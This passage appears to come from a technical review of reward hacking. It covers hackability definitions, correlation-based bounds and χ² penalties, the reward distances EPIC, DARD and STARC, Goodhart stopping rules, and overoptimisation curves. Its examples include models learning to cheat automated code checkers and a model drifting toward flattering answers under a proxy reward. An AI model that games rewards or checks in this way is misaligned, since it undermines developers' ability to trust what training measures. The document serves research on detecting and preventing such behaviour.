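
The theorem does not cover the size of the loss, which was only 0.05 in the example, or whether training would ever cause it. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked, although an unhackable one guarantees safety. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking it before deployment.

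### Finite sets and simplifications

A finite set of policies has gaps between its members, so a proxy can differ slightly from the true reward without reversing the ranking of any pair. If the model in the example had to give the same response every time, it would have only three policies, and the proxy with 0.6 would rank them correctly. A cruder proxy of 1, 1 and 0 would also be unhackable, because it ties the good response with the mediocre one but reverses no pair.

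Skalse and colleagues prove that finite sets of policies have non-constant, unhackable proxies that are not equivalent to the true reward. Their proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative. Any two policies with different true rewards must swap order along the way, and they must tie before they swap. Because there are finitely many policies, there is a first tie. The reward at that point is no longer equivalent to the true reward, but it is not hackable because no pair has reversed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Two policies always fail this condition, and a reward that ties them is constant across the set.

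A proxy is a simplification of the true reward if it ties some policies that the true reward ranks differently, keeps all existing ties and reverses no rankings. This matches the ordinary idea of a reward that leaves out detail, but designers cannot always choose which detail to leave out. In an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 possible strict orderings of the policies. For one of those 12, a simplification can tie the two worst policies, but no reward can tie the middle two without tying all four or reversing a pair.

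Researchers can also choose a finite set of policies that suits their purpose. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the repaired reward. Its guarantee of unhackability therefore does not cover the policies in between, including any that a developer might get by stopping training early.

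*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training on rewards from automatic checkers, considers the policies along an idealised training run. It distinguishes a growing share of cheats from hacking in Skalse's sense. Suppose training raises correct programs from 50% to 60% of all attempts and accepted cheats from 1% to 20%. Cheats then rise from 2% to 25% of accepted programs, but the true reward has also risen, so these two policies are not an inverted pair. Hacking in Skalse's sense begins only when correct programs become rarer while the acceptance rate rises, so a developer who watched only for that would miss a model that was rapidly learning to cheat.

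### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean any combination of the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, including none, which gives it eight deterministic policies. Its reward is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans, so each reward function can be written as three room values in that order. In case 1 of the table, the true reward is [1, 1, 1] and the proxy is [1, 0, 0]. In case 2, the true reward is [1, 1.5, 3] and the proxy is [1, 1, 1].

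| Rooms cleaned | Case 1: proxy | Case 1: true | Case 2: proxy | Case 2: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Attic and kitchen | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |
| All three | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5.5 |

Case 1 has exactly one inverted pair. Moving from "bedroom and kitchen" to "attic" raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

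Suppose the robot starts by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, and the budget b is the number of rooms for which it can change its decision. With one change it can add the attic, which raises the true reward to 3. With two changes it can swap one of its rooms for the attic, which leaves the true reward at 2. It needs three changes to clean only the attic. G(1) and G(2) are therefore 0, and G(3) is 1.

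All four policies that clean the attic have the same proxy reward, so the proxy doesn't determine which of them training will produce. The robot might add the attic to the rooms it already cleans. If cleaning also carried a small penalty for effort, however, the best policy would be to clean only the attic.

Asking for both the attic and the bedroom, with a proxy of [1, 1, 0], removes the inverted pair. This proxy is unhackable if the robot is deterministic, but it is not a simplification, because it values the attic above the kitchen, while the true reward treats them as equal. If the robot can act randomly, an inverted pair returns, as the theorem requires. For example, always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time earns a true reward of 1.5 and a proxy reward of 0.5, while cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both.

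Case 2 also has one inverted pair. Moving from "kitchen" to "attic and bedroom" raises the proxy from 1 to 2 and lowers the true reward from 3 to 2.5. But the proxy's single best policy, cleaning all three rooms, is also the best under the true reward. A fully trained robot would therefore do what its owner wants, and the only danger is stopping training at a bad intermediate policy. That danger would disappear if the kitchen were worth 2 instead of 3.

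Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rough rule for such cases, that the details a proxy leaves out should together matter less than any single detail it includes. They found no simple general rule, so a designer would have to check every pair of room combinations.

### From yes or no to a degree

By the definition alone, both cases are simply hackable. Graded measures separate them to different extents.

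| Measure | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest true loss in an inverted pair | 1 (33% of the maximum) | 0.5 (9% of the maximum) |
| Share of all pairs that are inverted | 1 in 28 | 1 in 28 |
| Rank agreement (Kendall's tau-b) | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Correlation when the robot cleans each room half the time | 0.58 | 0.91 |

Skalse and colleagues propose the first measure, which counts an inverted pair only if the true rewards of its two policies differ by more than a threshold ε. The score is the smallest ε at which no pair counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a similar version for learned simulators, in which the gap must exceed ε on both sides, and calls for more graded measures.

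Calculating this score requires the true reward of every policy, or some limit on how wrong the proxy can be. For example, if the proxy's error is at most c on every response, no inversion can lower the true reward by more than 2c. Such limits, like the distances between reward functions that other researchers have defined, are useful only when the largest error is small. The threshold also doesn't account for how likely training is to make the harmful move.

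Skalse and colleagues also propose weighting inverted pairs by the probability that training reaches them. They point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way, so it is no cause for concern that a policy with a low proxy reward and an enormous true reward exists. A simple policy of this kind is more worrying, because training may reach it early, leading the developers to trust the proxy, and then move away from that policy as optimisation continues.

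The starting point matters for the robot too. If it starts in case 1 by cleaning nothing and learns to clean the attic, its true reward rises from 0 to 1, and it never switches between the two policies in the inverted pair. Weighting by probability accounts for this, but it requires a forecast of which policies training will reach.

Measuring the share of inverted pairs requires no forecast, because every pair counts equally. But this measure does not distinguish the two cases, even though one inversion loses a third of the available reward and the other loses much less. With infinitely many policies, the result also depends on how the researcher samples them.

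A practical version compares the reward with human judgements. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which takes a person's preferences between pairs of recorded attempts and checks whether the reward orders them in the same way. The preferences need not cover every pair. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula, which is a standard measure of rank agreement called Kendall's tau-b:

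(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) · (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward order the same way, and Q is the number they order in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's judgement. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

If we use the true reward in place of the person's judgments, case 1 has P = 11, Q = 1, X = 10 and Y = 4, which gives 0.53. Most of the shortfall from 1 comes from ties, because the proxy ignores two rooms. A low coefficient can therefore mean that a reward is uninformative without being especially gameable. A high coefficient doesn't prove that a reward is safe, because people can judge only the attempts they see, so an exploit that nobody has recorded can't lower the coefficient.

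### Correlation under a starting policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe that designers usually picture ordinary behaviour and pick a proxy reward that tracks the goal under it. In one traffic simulation, the goal is a short average commute and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But a car controlled by reinforcement learning can raise the average speed by stopping on a motorway slip road and blocking everyone behind it, so that traffic on the main road never has to slow down for merging cars.

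Their definition has two parts. A reward counts as a proxy only if its correlation r with the true reward is positive under a base policy, such as ordinary driving or a language model before reinforcement learning:

r = average of [(proxy − its mean) / σ_proxy] × [(true − its mean) / σ_true]

The averages, means and standard deviations σ are taken over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Such a proxy is hackable if some policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the base policy.

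The first part excludes rewards that nobody would call a proxy, such as the negative of the true reward. The second sets a natural threshold, because a developer whose trained policy has a lower true reward than the base policy would have done better not to train. Case 1 of the cleaning robot is hackable under this definition if the base policy cleans each room half the time. Cleaning only the attic maximises the proxy but gives a true reward of 1, while the base policy gives 1.5. Case 2 is not hackable, since the only policy that maximises the proxy cleans the whole house. The definition matches intuition better than Skalse's in these cases, but it does not cover the risk that a developer stops training at a bad intermediate point.

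Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Let μ(s, a) be the visit counts of the new policy, rescaled to sum to 1, and μ₀(s, a) those of the base policy. The chi-squared divergence measures how far they are apart:

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1

The change in true reward then satisfies

(true gain) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [(proxy gain) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, then subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². Moving to a new policy can shift the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ², so the remainder's mean can rise by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from an increase in the true reward.

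In the earlier example, the coding model's programs are 50% correct, 49% failures and 1% cheats, and the correlation between passing and being correct is 0.98. Training that removes all the failures and keeps the ratio of correct programs to cheats has a χ² of 0.96. The bound guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.40, and it rises by 0.48. A policy that always cheats has a χ² of 99. The bound allows a loss of up to 0.505, and the actual loss is 0.50.

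Unlike G(b), the correlation bound is more favorable when the proxy gain is larger. But it also requires r and the divergence of the trained policy, so developers cannot calculate its final value before training. They can, however, estimate r beforehand and decide how much divergence to allow.

Estimating r requires a sample of the base policy's work with a reliable grade for each item. For a learned reward model, the error on such a sample gives a lower bound on r. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the variance of the true reward, then r is at least 1 − ε.

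A high correlation on its own is weak evidence of safety, because rare exploits hardly affect it. If the cheat in the example occurred once in 10,000 programs instead of once in 100, r would rise to 0.9998, but a policy that always cheats would still lose all the true reward. A sample of 1,000 programs would miss the cheat about 90% of the time and give a correlation of exactly 1. The formula accounts for this through χ², which would be 9,999 for the policy that always cheats, but this works only if r is known very precisely.

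The bound also does not cover behaviour that the base policy never produces. It requires μ to be zero wherever μ₀ is zero, because a correlation measured under the base policy gives no information about rewards elsewhere.

### Using the bound in training

Based on this bound, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy reward, in place of the usual KL penalty. The two penalties differ most for behaviour that was rare before training. Raising a response from 1% to 50% of all outputs gives a KL divergence of 1.6 and a χ² of 24. Raising it from 0.1% to 50% gives a KL divergence of only 2.8, but a χ² of 249.

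Laidlaw and colleagues also apply the penalty to visit counts rather than to the choice of action in each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the individual decisions but over time moves the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. For a language model that gives a single response, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

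They tested the method in five environments: traffic, diabetes, a pandemic simulation, a chatbot, and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. In the diabetes environment, the proxy puts low insulin costs ahead of the patient's health. The pandemic proxy omits the political consequences of lockdowns. The tomato robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

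| Environment | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visit counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

All five proxies correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimising each of them without a penalty made the true reward fall well below its starting value. This is evidence that the definition describes reward hacking. It does not show that r predicts the size of the loss. Testing that would require training on several proxies with different correlations in the same environment.

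The chatbot result needs particular caution because its "true" reward is itself a reward model, with 8 billion parameters to the proxy's 70 million. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on it because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too. In a separate comparison judged by GPT-4o mini, the chatbots trained with the χ² penalty beat the base policy in 52% to 54% of cases in all five runs. With the KL penalty, the results ranged from 12% to 54% because one run ended in reward hacking.

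Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replace the bound with the exact worst case. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy and calculate the one under which a given policy does worst. The result is

(true gain) / σ_true ≥ r·z − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − z²)

where z is the proxy gain divided by σ_proxy. In the programming example, this gives a gain of 0.48 for the policy that removes failures and a loss of 0.50 for the policy that always cheats, which are the actual values. Such precision is unusual, and comes from there being only three possible outcomes. With more outcomes, many different true rewards fit the same correlation, and the real one is rarely the worst.

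Liu and colleagues got better worst-case results by training against this worst case than by using the original method. They also found that policies trained with the original method still visited some states that the base policy never reached, where neither bound applies. Part of the cause was the network that estimates how much more often the new policy visits each state than the base policy does. Training this network more thoroughly greatly reduced visits to the states that the base policy never reached.

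Choosing r remains a problem, because a value too high makes the guarantee false and a value too low makes the policy so cautious that it gains little from training. Laidlaw and colleagues picked the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer cannot do when the true reward is unknown. Liu and colleagues instead tried several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The value they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for diabetes, and they acknowledge that there is currently no principled way to choose r.

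## Does the distance between two reward functions bound the harm?

Researchers can compare two reward functions over all the states and actions an agent might encounter, rather than correlating the rewards under a starting policy, and express the difference as one number. They have proved guarantees that a small distance means a small loss of true reward. Developers could use such guarantees to reject a bad proxy without training on it, but calculating the distance requires the true reward or a good estimate of it.

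### Why subtraction fails

In this example, a robot moves between a hall and a kitchen. At each step it either stays where it is or moves to the other room. It starts in the hall, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the true reward is 1 for every step that ends in the kitchen. The table compares the true reward with two others.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward | Opposite reward |
|---|---|---|---|
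| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 10 | −1 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The shaped reward gives 10 for entering the kitchen, subtracts 10 for leaving, and gives nothing for staying there. Every policy has the same return under it as under the true reward, even though the shaped reward looks like a different goal. Under both rewards, going to the kitchen and staying there has a return of 10, and moving back and forth forever has a return of about 5.3.

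The obvious measure of distance between two rewards is the length of their difference (the square root of the sum of its squares), but it can place a harmful reward closer to the true reward than a harmless one. By this measure, the opposite reward, which favors avoiding the kitchen, is only 2.8 away from the true reward, while the shaped reward, which ranks all policies correctly, is 13.5 away. Multiplying the true reward by ten is also harmless, yet it moves the reward 12.7 away.

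The shaped reward is an example of potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that follows action a. In the example, the potential is 0 in the hall and 10 in the kitchen. Over a whole attempt, each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so everything cancels except the potential of the starting state. All returns shift by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. Engineers often use potential shaping to give a learner hints before it reaches its goal, so a useful distance has to ignore it.

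### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The first step removes any potential shaping by converting each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. Giving a state a high potential lowers the average reward for leaving it, so these averages can be used to cancel the shaping. In the robot example, if all draws are equally likely, the true and shaped rewards both become 0.5 for a step that ends in the kitchen and −0.5 for a step that ends in the hall.

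The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions, where a transition is a state, an action and the state that follows. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, unrelated rewards about 0.71, and opposite rewards 1.

Gleave and colleagues proved that EPIC limits regret. If a policy is optimal for the proxy, the true return it loses compared with the best policy is at most

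16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward. K is large when the sample rarely includes the transitions that the two optimal policies make. For the robot, if the sample includes every combination of state, action and next state equally often, K is 8 and the bound is more than 900 times the distance. No policy in the example can lose more than 10, so the bound is uninformative unless the distance is below about 0.011.

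In practice, EPIC can be much more informative than its bound. Gleave and colleagues tested it on a maze task in which a simulated point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They measured the distance from the true reward to several other rewards, using transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. They then trained on each reward.

| Reward used in training | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert policy | Distance, mixture | True return after training |
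|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Inferred from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Training on the two learned rewards with small distances gave returns almost as good as the −5.2 from training on the true reward. Gleave and colleagues built another reward, Mirage, to break the method. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. The random policy rarely reaches that spot and the expert gains nothing by going there, so Mirage looks better than any of the learned rewards on either sample, but training on it produced the worst return in the table.

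The mixture exposed Mirage because the expert often gets around the wall and the random policy then strays from the goal. Gleave and colleagues recommend sampling a wide range of plausible transitions for this reason. But they knew where the exploit was, and a developer who doesn't know cannot be sure a sample includes it.

### DARD

EPIC's averages combine states at random, so they include transitions that can never happen, such as a robot jumping across a room in one step. A learned reward model has had no training on such transitions, and its scores for them may be arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, address this with DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance. It uses a model of the environment to draw states that could plausibly come next:

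C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state that could follow s, and S″ is one that could follow s′. The last term can still pair states that never follow each other, but those states are usually close together. The rest of the calculation is the same as for EPIC.

In a simulated robot-arm task, Wulfe and colleagues compared a reward learned from labels with one learned from preferences. Policies trained on them earned returns of 82.3 and 32.8, respectively. With transitions from a random policy, EPIC gave the worse reward a smaller distance from the true reward (0.165) than the better one (0.182). DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.050 for the better reward and 0.064 for the worse one.

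In the robot-arm task, a DARD distance of 0.064 was accompanied by a very large loss. In a second task, where an agent steers between bouncing balls, the reward learned from preferences had a larger distance of 0.110, but the return fell only from 12.0 to 10.8. The distances ranked these rewards correctly within each task, but they were not comparable between tasks.

The bouncing-balls task also shows that training on equivalent rewards can produce different results. The true reward and a shaped version of it have a DARD distance of 0, but training on them gave returns of 9.6 and 12.0. Shaping can make a good policy easier to find, and a distance based on how rewards rank policies does not measure that. Wulfe and colleagues warn that DARD is sensitive to noise when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as often happens in robotics with very short time steps.

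### STARC

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of distances that also ignores a second harmless change to a reward, called S′-redistribution. This changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. Suppose an action takes the robot to the kitchen half the time and to the hall half the time. A reward of 2 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall has the same average as a reward of 1 for either. Changing the reward for a transition that never happens is also S′-redistribution, because it has no effect on the average. Two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive rescaling.

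STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, removes these differences in three steps. The first is to canonicalise each reward, which means replacing all equivalent versions, apart from rescaling, with a single representative. One way to do this is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = average over possible next states S′ of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. In the robot example, V is 5 in both rooms under the true reward. Under the shaped reward it is 5 in the hall and −5 in the kitchen. Both rewards become 0.5 for a step to the kitchen and −0.5 for a step to the hall.

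The second step normalises each canonical reward by dividing it by its length, so that scale no longer matters. The third step measures the distance between the results. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a simple version of this method. For each reward function, it takes the shortest equivalent reward and rescales it to length 1. It then halves the straight-line distance between the two rescaled rewards, which gives a number from 0 to 1.

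Skalse and colleagues define two properties that a distance d should have. Let J₁ be the true return and J₂ the proxy return, and consider any move from a policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that does not lower the proxy return. The distance is sound if some constant U guarantees that

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

for all such moves and all pairs of rewards. The left side is the true return lost, and the bracket is the gap between the best and worst true returns available. The distance is complete if there is also a positive constant L such that, for every pair of rewards, at least one such move loses

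J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

A distance between reward functions is sound if a small distance guarantees low worst-case regret, and complete if low worst-case regret guarantees a small distance. All STARC distances have both properties, and any other distance that has both agrees with them to within constant factors. The theorem on gameability shows that almost every proxy permits some harmful move, and STARC distances give upper and lower limits on how harmful the worst move can be.

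EPIC is neither sound nor complete in this sense. Suppose the true and opposite rewards in the robot example both also gave 1,000 for choosing "stay" and ending up in the other room, which cannot happen. They would still rank policies in opposite orders, but the large shared reward would dominate their correlation. If the sample included all combinations equally, their EPIC distance would be only about 0.001. Skalse and colleagues use the same idea in their proof, shrinking two opposite rewards and adding a large component that no policy can collect.

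This is consistent with the bound that Gleave and colleagues proved, because their bound grows with the size of the rewards, including rewards that no policy can earn. Skalse and colleagues compare the loss with the range of returns that policies can actually earn, which is more relevant to a developer. But Gleave and colleagues deliberately made EPIC independent of the environment, so that the distance would still apply if the environment changed and previously impossible transitions became possible.

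EPIC is not complete because it can treat equivalent rewards as different. For example, two reward functions may both give reward only for one action in one state, but divide it differently among the possible next states. Under both, a policy scores higher the more it takes that action in that state, so they rank policies identically, but EPIC gives them a positive distance.

Skalse and colleagues prove that DARD is not complete either, using an environment that cycles through three states whatever the agent does. Two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions are equivalent in this environment, but their DARD distance is positive. Whether DARD is sound is still an open question.

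### How well each distance tracks regret

Skalse and colleagues also compared 223 distances in small, randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions. They generated 49,152 pairs of reward functions and calculated how closely each distance correlated with the regret from optimising one reward instead of the other.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
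| STARC, using ordinary length | 0.856 |
| STARC, using the sum of absolute values | 0.873 |

STARC's canonicalisation method beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 combinations of the other two steps. Those steps mattered too, since measuring length by the largest single value reduced the correlation for EPIC's method to 0.052. Because the rewards were random, the experiment doesn't test whether any distance can rank several plausible proxies for the same task.

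STARC distances are harder to estimate when the environment is too large to calculate them exactly. In the robot-arm simulator that Wulfe and colleagues used, Skalse and colleagues used sampling to estimate the distance, on a scale from 0 to 2, between the true reward and four others. The order was right, with an equivalent reward closest and the opposite reward furthest. But the estimate for the equivalent reward was 0.90, when its actual distance is 0. Sampling noise raises the estimate because errors in either direction count as distance. An estimate that far off can still rank rewards, but it is little use for bounding regret.

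### The angle between proxy and true reward

The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides, and each reward points in some direction through it. Every STARC distance between two rewards is within constant factors of the angle θ between their directions. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) used this angle to study how training on a proxy can first help and then harm as optimisation continues.

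Suppose a language model can answer a question in three ways. Each of the two proxies below makes an angle of 41° with the true reward.

| Answer | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The possible policies form a triangle, and at each corner the model gives only one type of answer: careful, flattering or wrong. The model starts in the middle, giving each type a third of the time, which earns a true reward of 0.50. Training on proxy A at first makes careful and flattering answers more common and wrong ones rarer. When wrong answers disappear, 44% of answers are careful and 56% are flattering, and the true reward has risen to 0.72.

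The policy has now reached an edge of the triangle and has to change direction. It can raise the proxy further only by replacing careful answers with flattering ones, so the true reward falls back to 0.50. With proxy B, flattering answers disappear first. Training then replaces wrong answers with careful ones, and the true reward rises to 1.

In Karwowski and colleagues' general explanation, the true reward rises at first if the angle between the two reward functions is below 90° and training starts away from any boundary. Each time the policy reaches a boundary, its path bends, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The proxy also rises more slowly after each bend, which makes a fall in the true reward more likely as training continues, though a smaller angle makes it less likely.

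They tested how often this happens in grid worlds, random environments and branching trees, using proxies at various angles from a random true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. That figure depends on which environments and rewards they chose, so it is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

The geometry also leads to a stopping rule. Training should stop before the first step for which

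(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in visit counts) < sin θ · ‖R₂‖

where ‖R₂‖ is the length of the proxy after projecting it onto the space of visit counts. This length is also the fastest rate at which any movement can raise the proxy. When the inequality holds, some possible true reward within angle θ of the proxy would fall during the step, so continuing is no longer guaranteed to be safe.

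For an angle of 41°, the rule stops training when the proxy's rate of gain drops below 65% of its maximum. With proxy A, the rate drops to 19% at the edge of the triangle, so training stops with a true reward of 0.72. With proxy B, the rate drops only to 76%, and training continues to the best policy.

The rule can sacrifice reward because it guards against every true reward within the angle. If proxy A had been exactly right, the rule would have stopped training at 0.91 instead of 1. In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. They gave the rule the correct angle, but the guarantee no longer holds if a developer's estimate of the angle is too small.

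### Using a distance before training

The main obstacle is that all these methods require the true reward. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that comparison with it is "rarely possible outside of benchmarks". The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distances when researchers already have data with true rewards.

A trusted stand-in for the true reward can help, even if evaluating it takes a lot of resources. If the stand-in is at most 0.05 from the true reward, and a proxy that takes fewer resources is 0.10 from the stand-in, the proxy is at most 0.15 from the true reward. Someone still has to establish the 0.05 bound. Gleave and colleagues also suggest comparing reward models trained in different ways and placing more trust in large groups of models that agree. This agreement is weaker evidence, because models trained on similar data could be open to the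 same exploit.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest that developers could estimate the angle from expert judgements, or from the learning algorithm and the amount of training data. The second option calls for caution. Skalse and Abate used STARC to analyse inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from someone's behaviour, and found that slightly wrong assumptions about how people act can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

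The need to know the environment's dynamics is a less serious problem, because developers can estimate a STARC distance by sampling transitions from a simulator, without a formula for how the environment works. The estimate may still take a lot of computation. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that calculating V can take as much work as learning a policy, which these distances are meant to avoid. They also criticise EPIC and DARD for needing a sample that covers most transitions, and propose another distance that works better when transitions are missing.

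Even an exact distance may not distinguish a good proxy from a bad one. Proxies A and B have the same STARC distance from the true reward, about 0.35 in the version used by Skalse and Abate, and the same worst-case loss, 0.6. Proxy A, for instance, gives the same score to a model that is always careful and one that flatters 80% of the time and is wrong otherwise, although their true rewards are 1 and 0.4. The equal distances match the equal worst-case losses, but full training gives a true reward of 0.5 with A and 1 with B. Constants such as U and K make the problem worse, because two proxies with different distances may both have bounds larger than any possible loss.

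*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found almost no relation between the EPIC distance from a reference reward to repeatedly redesigned rewards and how well the trained policies scored within each task. The rank correlation was −0.08 on one set of simulated robot tasks and 0.08 on another, although it reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks. The sample came only from competent policies, the kind of narrow sample that missed Mirage, so the result is stronger evidence against this way of using EPIC than against reward distances in general.

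No published work seems to apply EPIC, DARD or STARC to the rewards used to train language models. Nyanhongo and colleagues tested their distance on games, robotics and medical records, and say that researchers evaluate language-model rewards with benchmarks. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a study of imperfect rewards for language models, lists its reward models by their scores on one such benchmark, RewardBench2. One of its experiments uses a separate reward model as the true reward, and researchers could calculate a distance in a similar set-up.

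The calculation would be fairly simple for a model that answers each prompt once. No further states follow the answer, so potential shaping only adds the same constant to every score for a given prompt. Researchers could subtract each prompt's average score and then compare the two rewards by their correlation across responses. However, a highly gameable reward could have a distance close to zero if the sample contains no exploits, as with the correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues use.

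## How much optimisation can a reward take before true performance falls?

Researchers can optimise a proxy reward by increasing amounts and record the true reward as they go. The resulting overoptimisation curve takes the optimiser into account, which a distance between two reward functions does not. Unlike G(b), the curve does not describe the worst case. Best-of-n sampling can produce such a curve without any training, but researchers still need a stand-in for the true reward.

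### The gold-model experiment

Paying people to grade enough responses at every level of optimisation is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold model", as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 pairs of responses, treating the response that the gold model scored higher in each pair as the preferred one. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

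These models are from the GPT-3 generation, but researchers still use the design. Its main limitation is that it cannot detect errors in the gold model, including any that the proxies share.

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the gold score R followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α sets how fast the score rises at first and β how strongly it bends down. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance.

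The KL divergence of best-of-n has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the share of responses that a given response outscores. Best-of-n multiplies that response's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the formula is the average of the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses. The table uses invented gold and proxy curves, both with α = 1, with β = 0.2 for the gold curve and β = 0.05 for the proxy curve.

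| n | KL divergence | d | Gold score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 1.26 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 1.96 | 1.19 | 1.77 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 1.25 | 2.14 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 2.66 |

The gold score peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples. Going from 1,024 samples to 60,000 raises the proxy score by 24% and lowers the gold score by 7%.

The KL formula assumes that no two responses have the same score, so it does not hold for a verifier that only marks responses as pass or fail. On the earlier coding problem, where 51% of programs pass, the KL divergence of best-of-n never exceeds 0.67, however large n is.

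For reinforcement learning, the curve that fitted best was

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

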